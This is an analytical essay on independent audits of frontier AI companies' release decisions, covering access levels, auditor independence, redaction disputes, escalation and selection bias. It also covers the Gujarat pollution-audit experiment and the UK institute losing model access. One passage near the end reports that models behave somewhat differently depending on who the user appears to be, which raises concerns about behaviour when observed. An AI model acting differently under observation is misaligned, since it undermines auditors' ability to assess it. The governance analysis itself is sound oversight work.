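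An AAL-1 audit would therefore probably miss the omission in the filter case. An AAL-2 audit might catch it, because auditors at that level rerun a sample of the company's tests and talk to people on several teams. It could still miss the omission if the sample left out the Spanish tests, and auditors get routine access to internal messages only at AAL-3 and above. These are expectations, not measured detection rates.

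The scale combines access to models with access to the organisation, which may be inconvenient for an auditor who wants only to check release decisions. To reach AAL-2, the auditor would need partial access to the workings of the company's main systems as well as its decision records, but system access is of little use for checking whether an executive approved an exemption. Brundage and colleagues would reply that narrow audits often describe the part they examine accurately but give a false picture of the company as a whole. Starting from a full inventory of launches reduces that danger, but an auditor who examines only release decisions still should not claim to have assessed the company's overall risk.

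### Three designs for a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues sketch three designs for the compliance reviews described earlier. In the "minimalist" design, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) reads structural sources and judges the company against the framework as written. The review takes place when the company wants one. The company announces only that the review happened, and it does not have to delay any launch until the result is in.

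The "more ambitious" design adds an AI evaluation firm, procedural documents and staff interviews. The reviewers turn the framework into a short list of controls and check them every year. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, possibly including a launch, until it complies in a few key areas. The "comprehensive" design also gives reviewers access to operational and technical sources, such as message threads, walkthroughs, system logs and test results. It uses a fuller list of controls, pairs the accounting firm with experts in particular risks, and ends with a public summary.

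The minimalist design is inexpensive and secure, but it could rarely detect a bad release decision. In the filter case, the reviewer would see that the board had sensible terms of reference and would find nothing wrong. The more ambitious design gives the reviewer a fair chance of spotting the omission, because it includes access to the approval emails and the tester. It looks like the best value for a first audit of release decisions. The comprehensive design would add the chat thread and the database, but it would take much more staff time and create much greater security risks.

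Combining firms makes sense because no single type is good at everything, according to Homewood and colleagues' ratings from May 2025. The Big Four have long experience of compliance work and handling secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI well but had never carried out a compliance review at that time. An accountant could trace how the medical filter was approved without realising that English-only tests were inadequate. An AI evaluator could spot that immediately but might not think to ask for a list of exemptions.

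Homewood and colleagues also consider grading a company's processes on a five-step maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized", instead of checking individual controls. This may encourage steady improvement, but it suits release decisions less well, because a company with a mature review process can still exempt a launch that needed review.

### Parity of access and refusals

Nobody can list every document an auditor will need before the audit begins. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose parity of access, meaning that the auditor gets the same access as employees who do comparable work. They suggest comparing the auditor with the company's internal risk assessors or, for research on how models behave, with its senior alignment researchers. The auditor's access would then change as the company does, so if the internal assessors get a new monitoring tool, the auditor gets it too. Charnock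 and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to give an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

Parity's weakness is that it depends on which employee the company picks for the comparison. An internal risk assessor may see every test result but never see the board's minutes or the executives' messages. If a company withholds information from its own assessors, strict parity lets it withhold the same information from the auditor. For release decisions, a better comparison would be the person who manages the review board's paperwork, since that person should see the submissions, objections and overrides. Charnock and colleagues include board minutes and deployment decision records among the documents companies could share, so they evidently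 don't mean parity to exclude these records.

Under the proposal, the company should also grant requests for additional information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the auditor. A reason such as "this thread contains a customer's unreleased product plans" is specific enough for the auditor to suggest a solution, such as removing the customer's name, while "security" would be too vague. The company could still refuse any request, but the auditor would have a list of refusals and reasons that could go in the report.

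Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences, meaning that they treat missing evidence as a bad sign, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite financial auditing standards as precedents, but financial auditors who can't get enough evidence normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is milder than drawing an adverse inference. The milder response seems fairer here, because a company may have a good reason for refusing but explain it badly. Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to settle access disputes quickly, so that a company can't win one by waiting.

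### How companies can share secrets safely

AI companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though this figure doesn't show how often audits cause such incidents.

The most detailed treatment of the problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google funded the work, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access to a model adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rate permission to alter a model's internal workings as the most dangerous, and asking the model questions and reading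 test results as among the least dangerous overall. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative".

This is mostly good news for an audit of release decisions, because the auditor needs to read records and has no reason to alter a model. But Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for test results. A test report can reveal a model's known weaknesses, and a good decision file contains many such reports, so even an audit based entirely on documents needs serious security. Their framework covers access to models, not to minutes or messages, so applying it to those records requires some guesswork.

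Other fields already let outsiders read confidential material without taking it away. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives inspectors a lockable office with individual workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, where staff log every inspection and nobody may remove a copy. This precedent is encouraging because the two sides are often direct competitors.

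An AI company could use similar arrangements. The auditor would work on the company's premises, on a company-managed laptop, with access only to what the audit requires. The laptop would log each file the auditor opened, and the auditor's account would expire automatically on an agreed date. It is important to control copying as well as to select people carefully. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

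Vetting auditors and restricting their later jobs can reduce the risk they pose. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends to check the state's nuclear sites. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. But a company could abuse a right to reject individual auditors, so it should have to give a reason for each rejection.

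For the most sensitive items, Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers. A few people see the confidential material and stay out of decisions where knowing it could create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, one team member could read an unreleased model's security report and tell the rest of the team whether it supports the company's claim, but they couldn't check that person's judgement.

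Security controls can also undermine the audit. If the company logs every file the auditor opens, it learns what the auditor suspects and may even identify the employee who gave a tip. Company lawyers who inspect the auditor's notes learn the same things. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. A security team that doesn't report to the managers under review could keep the document access logs, and a neutral third party could hold the auditor's notes. Lawyers could then check only the material that leaves the building. These arrangements slow the audit, and Hurel and colleagues found that companies still decide on access case by case, so auditors may have to negotiate them again each time.

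### Matching the access to the question

An auditor who starts with a precise question can often ask for much less than full access. The table lists some typical questions about a release, the least access that could plausibly answer each one, and what would remain uncertain.

| Audit question | Least access that could answer it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules require a review of this change? | The policy in force that day and a precise description of the change | Whether the description is accurate |
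| Did every launch go through review? | A launch inventory drawn from the deployment system, and the list of decision files | Whether the reviews were any good |
| Did users receive the version that the board approved? | The approval, and read-only access to deployment records, hashes and settings | Whether the approved version was safe |
| Did the company meet the conditions of approval? | Rollout logs and dated monitoring results | Whether the conditions were strict enough |
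| Did the team leave a known risk out of its submission? | The submission, a dated index of all test results, and interviews with testers; a targeted message search if accounts conflict | Whether the omission was deliberate |
| Did the board answer the main objection? | The decision file and a private interview with the objector | Whether other people kept quiet |
| Did an executive put pressure on the reviewers? | Separate interviews with several reviewers; messages if accounts conflict | What people said in unrecorded conversations |
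| Does the board seriously examine the evidence? | Attendance at several meetings, and the files for the same decisions | How the board behaves without an observer |
| Does a safeguard that the board relied on work? | Permission to test the live safeguard | Whether it will still work after the next change |
| Did the company hide a model from the auditor? | AAL-3 access, including records of how the company used its computing power | Whether someone tampered with those records |

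## Who appoints the auditor, who controls the report and who must act on it

An auditor with excellent access can still write a lenient report. If the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract, the auditor has a financial reason not to upset the company. Even without bribery, a company can hire whichever firm has been most lenient with similar companies, so auditors win business by becoming known for leniency. Companies that want only a favourable report also have no reason to pay for careful work, which lowers both the price and the quality of audits.

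Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies also have most of the say over the terms. An assessor who dislikes the terms can turn down the work but can't impose better ones. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four credible but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

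### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured air and water pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the regulator.

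The regulator already recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

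Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a reformed audit system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

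Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

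The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better firms. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the reformed system put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while back-checks put only 14% there.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more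 than tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could keep the higher fee and carry on as before if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

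### What may not carry over to AI

Forty-two audit firms were working in Gujarat in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Far fewer organisations could competently review a frontier AI company's release decisions. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three firms can do the job and one of them already works for the company.

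A pollution auditor spends about a day on each visit to a plant, but an auditor of release decisions might need weeks to understand an AI company's deployment system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. That would suit audits of AI companies, but it would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the staff.

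Back-checks would need redesigning for AI companies because there would be so few audits. In Gujarat, where 20% of readings were back-checked, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^10, if the checks were independent). If five AI companies each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean repeating one. It would be better for a second auditor to recheck a sample of decision files from every audit. The second auditor could confirm that a file exists, or that an approval came before the launch, about as objectively as an engineer can repeat a pollution reading. But the auditors' pay shouldn't depend on whether they agree about the board's reasoning, because each would then have an incentive to guess what the other would write.

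Finally, random assignment needs an authority that can make a company accept an auditor it didn't choose. Gujarat's regulator had that power, but a voluntary scheme doesn't. AI auditors may have more reason to protect their reputations than Gujarat's did, because there are few of them and their critics know them well. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have this stronger incentive even when clients hire them directly, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

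### Safeguards and their costs

Companies can promise an "independent" audit without saying what the word means. In September 2026, a White House accord called on AI developers to have outsiders assess their safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter requirements. The objection still seems right, because without a definition, "independent" could describe a firm reviewing controls it helped to design.

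Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard. Registered American audit firms must disclose in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Charnock and colleagues consider disclosure especially important in AI because few people have the necessary expertise. A ban on everyone who has ever had ties to a leading AI company would exclude many of the best evaluators. However, disclosure does not remove a conflict, and readers have to guess how much the conflict influenced the findings.

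Disclosure rules can also miss important ties. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator reviews a company he co-founded with his sister, who still works there and, halfway through the review, offers him a job at four times his salary.

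An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), shows that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, and that the head of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties could create bias, but they aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding. A former employee may also know better than most where a company's problems are likely to be.

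Rotation replaces evaluators before they grow too close to the company. But each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and there have to be enough qualified people to rotate. Where there are too few, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the same evaluation organisation who don't work inside the company periodically review the findings. That would guard against the evaluators' personal loyalties, but not against the organisation's wish to keep its contract.

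Cooling-off periods help protect a company's secrets and can also protect the auditor's independence. Evaluators who can't go straight to a job at the company they have just reviewed have less reason to impress it. The restriction may make evaluators harder to recruit, because AI companies are among the most obvious places for them to work next. Paying evaluators during the waiting period would help, but someone would have to fund it.

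Outside payment deals with the conflict more directly. A central pool like Gujarat's needs someone to collect the money, set the fees and choose the auditors, and if the industry controls the pool, the conflict remains. Donations avoid company money but raise Bak-Coleman's question about the donors' own investments. The Forum takes a middle position. It says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, give them other significant business or make payment depend on the findings, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary fee. Even a flat fee depends indirectly on the findings if the company can decline to renew the contract after a bad report. A multi-year contract that the company can't end early because of a finding would reduce that pressure.

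Accreditation would set minimum qualifications and subject auditors to quality reviews. Desai acknowledges that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, and it could also shut out small specialist evaluators. Accreditation would probably improve auditors' competence more than their honesty. Gujarat already certified and rotated its auditors before the experiment, and they still filed false reports, so changing who appoints and pays auditors and who rechecks their work looks like the higher priority.

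### The dispute over publication

If a company controls the report, even an auditor it neither chose nor paid can't inform the public. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

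The companies were worried about trade secrets, particularly that evaluators working inside their offices could take information to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators.

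Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters and already used by some companies, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If that summary is accurate, those companies have accepted much looser terms.

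Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for factual errors, since a new evaluator will probably make more of them. But a company can correct errors without the right to approve the report. That right can also influence the report before the company exercises it, because an evaluator who needs approval may leave out whatever would delay it. OpenAI's practice is better, although a small cut can matter more than a large one if it removes the number on which the conclusion depends.

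Evaluators warned that the companies' control put the independence of their tests at risk, according to *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026). Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

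### The Forum's conditions and Amodei's redaction terms

Evaluators had set out their collective position a few weeks earlier, on September 18, in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum. The signatories include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the heads of several evaluation organisations that would benefit from the letter's terms.

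The signatories ask each company to give evaluators independence and full editorial control. They also ask it to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees, narrower non-disclosure agreements, and the right to prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board. They would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report.

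The signatories would give a company a limited time to remove material from the published report, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, would let the company remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

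The two proposals are similar, but Amodei's exceptions are broader. Almost any bad news about safety could count as "commercially sensitive", because it might drive customers away. The exception for legally privileged material could also encourage a company to route more of its safety discussions through lawyers. Without the Forum's time limit, a company could hold up a report until the product had been replaced.

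Whoever decides whether a sentence falls under an exception can determine whether readers see a finding. Suppose an auditor writes that the review board approved a looser medical filter that let through 3% of dangerous test questions, when the company's limit was 2%. The company objects that the figures would help attackers. It could remove only the figures and still let readers know that the filter exceeded the company's own limit, but if it removed the whole sentence, they would lose the finding too. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. The evaluator must be able to make that statement without the company's approval, or the company could remove it too.

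Companies have so far kept varying degrees of control over what outside reviewers publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, although the published version omits some supporting context without marking every gap. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. They still published a detailed report, but this depended on OpenAI's restraint because the contract did not guarantee it.

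### How much to publish

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. The table applies them to the earlier example of the team that left Spanish test results out of its submission.

| Level | What the public would learn | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing | Least risk of leaks and lawsuits, so companies may be more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix anything |
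| Bare notice | Who reviewed the company, when and for what purpose | Confirms that a review took place | Readers may assume that the company passed |
| Summary report | That the board approved a launch without seeing the Spanish results, what access the auditor had and what it recommended | Takes less work and exposes fewer secrets than a full report | Readers can't check the evidence, and the company may press to leave out near misses |
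| Detailed report | How the auditor found the results, which accounts conflicted and what remains unresolved | Outsiders can judge the reasoning | More work, more arguments over redactions and a greater risk of exposing weaknesses |

Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues note that this could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But companies would mostly use the clause after bad results, and readers of the notice couldn't tell whether the company had suppressed a report or had never planned to publish one. A company can avoid this ambiguity by announcing before the audit how much it will publish.

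Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would publish a response setting out which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others. For release decisions, a standard summary could probably deliver much of the benefit at a lower cost. It could count launches, missing decision files, overruled objections and unmet conditions, which would reveal little about how a model works. The auditor could then report in detail only on launches that raise serious concerns.

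### Where an adverse finding goes

Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Apollo Research, which does embedded evaluations itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. In Gujarat, too, honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that the regulator was likely to punish.

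Suppose the auditor in the Spanish example confirms that the filter still fails in Spanish and people are using it. The auditor could simply tell the team. Charnock and colleagues found no formal escalation process in METR's public account of its first review inside Anthropic, yet Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. Informal reporting can work well when a repair is easy and everyone agrees it's needed. But a company may be slower to withdraw a filter its customers like.

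**The safety officer.** A formal process would usually start with a designated senior employee who must review the finding and oversee the response, so that the team that caused the problem doesn't handle it. But the officer may have little power over the product, or an incentive to play the finding down. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps to decide on releases, so a complaint about a launch could go to someone who approved it. The auditor should be able to take findings about release decisions directly to the next level.

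The obvious recipient of serious or unresolved concerns is the board of directors or a trust, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A finding can stall before reaching them if nobody has defined "serious" or "unresolved". The auditor may also have left before the deadline for a repair, and may not find out until the next review that nothing was done. Management may soften a finding when presenting it, which is why the Forum asks for unfiltered communication with the board. The directors need enough independence to disagree with the chief executive and enough authority to restrict the product, because a body that can only ask questions may get a reassuring answer and leave the filter in place.

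If the board doesn't act, the auditor could send a largely unredacted report to a public authority, which may be able to investigate or order the company to fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this for exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety. The audit agreement would name the authority, the threshold for reporting and any information the auditor must still withhold. They treat this option as an addition to their initial recommendations, partly because companies may refuse voluntary audits that could end in a report to the government. Reporting can also fail if the authority has no power over the product or no staff who understand the evidence.

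Deadlines would make these steps harder to stall. For example, the agreement could give the safety officer 14 days to fix the filter or explain in writing why it should stay. The finding would then go to the board automatically. The auditor wouldn't have to accuse anyone of bad faith, and management couldn't keep the finding from the directors by prolonging the discussion. The right period would depend on the danger, since two weeks is too long for a fault that someone is already exploiting.

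Whistleblower protection is for cases where these routes don't exist or have failed. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the AI company or their own employer. Protection from the employer matters because an evaluation organisation may soften a report to keep a client, and perhaps only its own staff would know. An agreement can help by making exceptions to confidentiality, preserving any legal whistleblowing rights, and promising that the company won't sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

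Such protection is a poor substitute for a working escalation process, because it relies on one person being willing to risk their career. A company will want notice before an evaluator discloses its secrets, so it can protect them, but a long notice period gives it time to delay the disclosure or discourage the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to decide which information and events the protection should cover. If the agreement leaves this vague, an evaluator who has found a real danger may stay silent for fear of breaking the contract.

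## What an audit on request can and cannot show

Good terms for publication and escalation do not help if the company never invites an auditor, or invites one only when it expects a good result. Like most outside checks of frontier AI companies so far, METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI took place on request, meaning that the company invited or agreed to them and could have refused.

An audit as of right is one that someone other than the company can start. The right may come from a law, a licence or a contract that the company can't end at will. Charnock and colleagues point to American statutes that govern on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A meat producer, for example, can't postpone an inspection until its plant is cleaner.

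An auditor may do the same work whether or not the company chose the occasion for the audit. But if the company chose it, a good result partly reflects that choice, and readers can infer less from the result about decisions that nobody audited.

### What the company controls

The company first decides whether to have an audit at all. Published safety frameworks leave this open even for tests of models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's for independent evaluations "when available and feasible". Either company could skip an outside check on a particular launch without breaking its commitment. A reader who finds no report on that launch can't tell whether the company had no auditor available or had something to hide.

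The company also chooses when the audit happens and which product it covers. It might wait until it has cleared a backlog of missing approvals, or offer its carefully reviewed flagship chatbot rather than a product that skipped review. Even an accurate report would then support conclusions only about the product and period the company chose.

A company that controls the evidence can weaken an audit by withholding records or by handing over far too many. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). In either case, "we found no evidence of a bypass" means little unless the auditor explains what they were able to examine.

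Finally, the company can limit how long the auditor stays. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six. If OpenAI had insisted on two, the auditors would have had to leave some questions open, and a reader might have mistaken those gaps for evidence that there were no problems.

### How selection distorts the results

An invented example shows how much the choice of product can matter. A company has made ten release decisions, seven sound and three flawed, and has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly. It invites auditors to examine only the decisions it thinks were sound, and they assess every one of those correctly. The table gives the average result if many companies did the same.

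| | Company thinks it was sound and invites auditors | Company thinks it was flawed and doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Flawed decisions | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| All decisions | 6.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Share flawed | 10% | 63% | 30% |

The auditors would find that about 10% of the decisions they examined were flawed (0.6/6.2), although the true share is 30%. About half the time (0.8³, or 51%), the company would screen out all three flawed decisions and the auditors would find nothing wrong.

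The distortion grows as the company gets better at recognising its own mistakes. If it could only guess, it would be right 50% of the time, and 30% of the audited decisions would be flawed, the same share as among the rest. If it were right 95% of the time, only about 2% of the audited decisions would be flawed.

A reader could correct for the selection if they knew how good the company's judgement was, but they usually won't know this. An audited rate of 10% is consistent with a true rate of 10% if the company was guessing, 31% if it was right 80% of the time, and 50% if it was right 90% of the time.

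None of this requires dishonesty. A manager may want to show auditors the company's best work, or may steer them away from a messy launch to save everyone time. Selection can also go the other way, as when OpenAI invited METR and Redwood after something had gone badly wrong. If the company in the example invited auditors to review only the decisions it thought were flawed, they would find flaws in 63% of them, and readers would judge the company too harshly. Readers need to know how the sample was chosen before relying on any failure rate.

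### Who starts the audit, and when

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between ad hoc, periodic, event-based and unannounced assessments, and consider continuous assessments separately. The table shows how these options apply to audits of release decisions.

| Timing | Who or what starts it | What it is likely to catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The company | Problems the company already wants help with | Problems it would rather not show |
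| Periodic | An agreed date | Lasting weaknesses, and repairs that nobody finished | Short-lived faults in live systems, and anything staff tidy up beforehand |
| Event-triggered | An incident or major change defined in advance | The causes of a known failure, and risky new launches | Slow decline, and events the company doesn't report or classes as minor |
| Unannounced | The auditor | Ordinary working habits, and files that staff haven't had time to complete | Faults that appear between visits |
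| Continuous | Nobody, since the auditor is always there | Exceptions as executives grant them, and whether repairs last | Anything outside the agreed scope, and habits the auditor has stopped noticing |

The frequency of audits matters most when auditors test live systems. If a faulty medical filter is in use for two weeks, an auditor who tests the product on one random day of the year has about a 4% chance of catching it, and one who tests on four random days has about a 14% chance. An auditor who reads the decision files could find the same fault months later, if the company kept the files. An annual audit of release decisions can therefore cover the whole year, though it will sometimes find faults too late to protect users.

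Surprise visits mainly stop people from preparing, but notice may also affect the models. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, although the effects were small on average. Chiodo concludes that auditors need to sample a model under conditions that don't suggest it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because a random sample of conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems (Krywko). Auditors also need badges, laptops and security clearance before an unannounced audit, or they will spend the visit waiting for access.

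Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They would accept periodic reviews of flexible length until continuous assessment is feasible. Chiodo worries, however, that auditors with continuous access may get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the team's members gradually would reduce this risk without interrupting the assessment.

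### Why findings go out of date

If an auditor establishes that the review board approved a filter on March 3 without seeing the Spanish test results, that finding will stay true because it describes a past event. But a finding that the filter works, or that the company's approval process catches risky changes, may be out of date the following week if the company changes the filter or the process.

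Frequent small updates can quickly make an audit finding out of date. Suppose a company updates its product every week, and each update has a 2% chance of undermining whatever the auditor checked. The chance that the finding still holds after n weeks is 0.98^n, or 77% after three months, 59% after six and 35% after a year. The 2% is invented, and a real company's updates would vary greatly in risk, but even at a rate this low, an annual certificate would be more likely wrong than right by the time it expired.

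Charnock and colleagues warn of this problem with the systems that monitor a company's internal AI agents, because companies keep changing those systems as they deploy new agents. Release reviews have the same problem, since a new approval form, a new head of the board or a new exemption for minor updates can change how they work. An auditor can help readers by stating which versions and dates each finding covers. In an audit on request, however, the company also decides whether anyone comes back to check for later changes.

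### The models withheld from the UK's testers

Companies can easily stop giving auditors voluntary access, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in September 2026. The government set up AISI in 2023, and leading companies had let it test their models before release, though no law required it. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving AISI access. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

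Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the American government to include international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office would say only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that the US government alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

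Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

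*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the institute also lacks access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, which had publicly restricted Mythos 5.1, than for OpenAI, which had let the institute test its more powerful GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. OpenAI's earlier cooperation is compatible with the White House's policy only if American officials had already tested Astra or made an exception for it.

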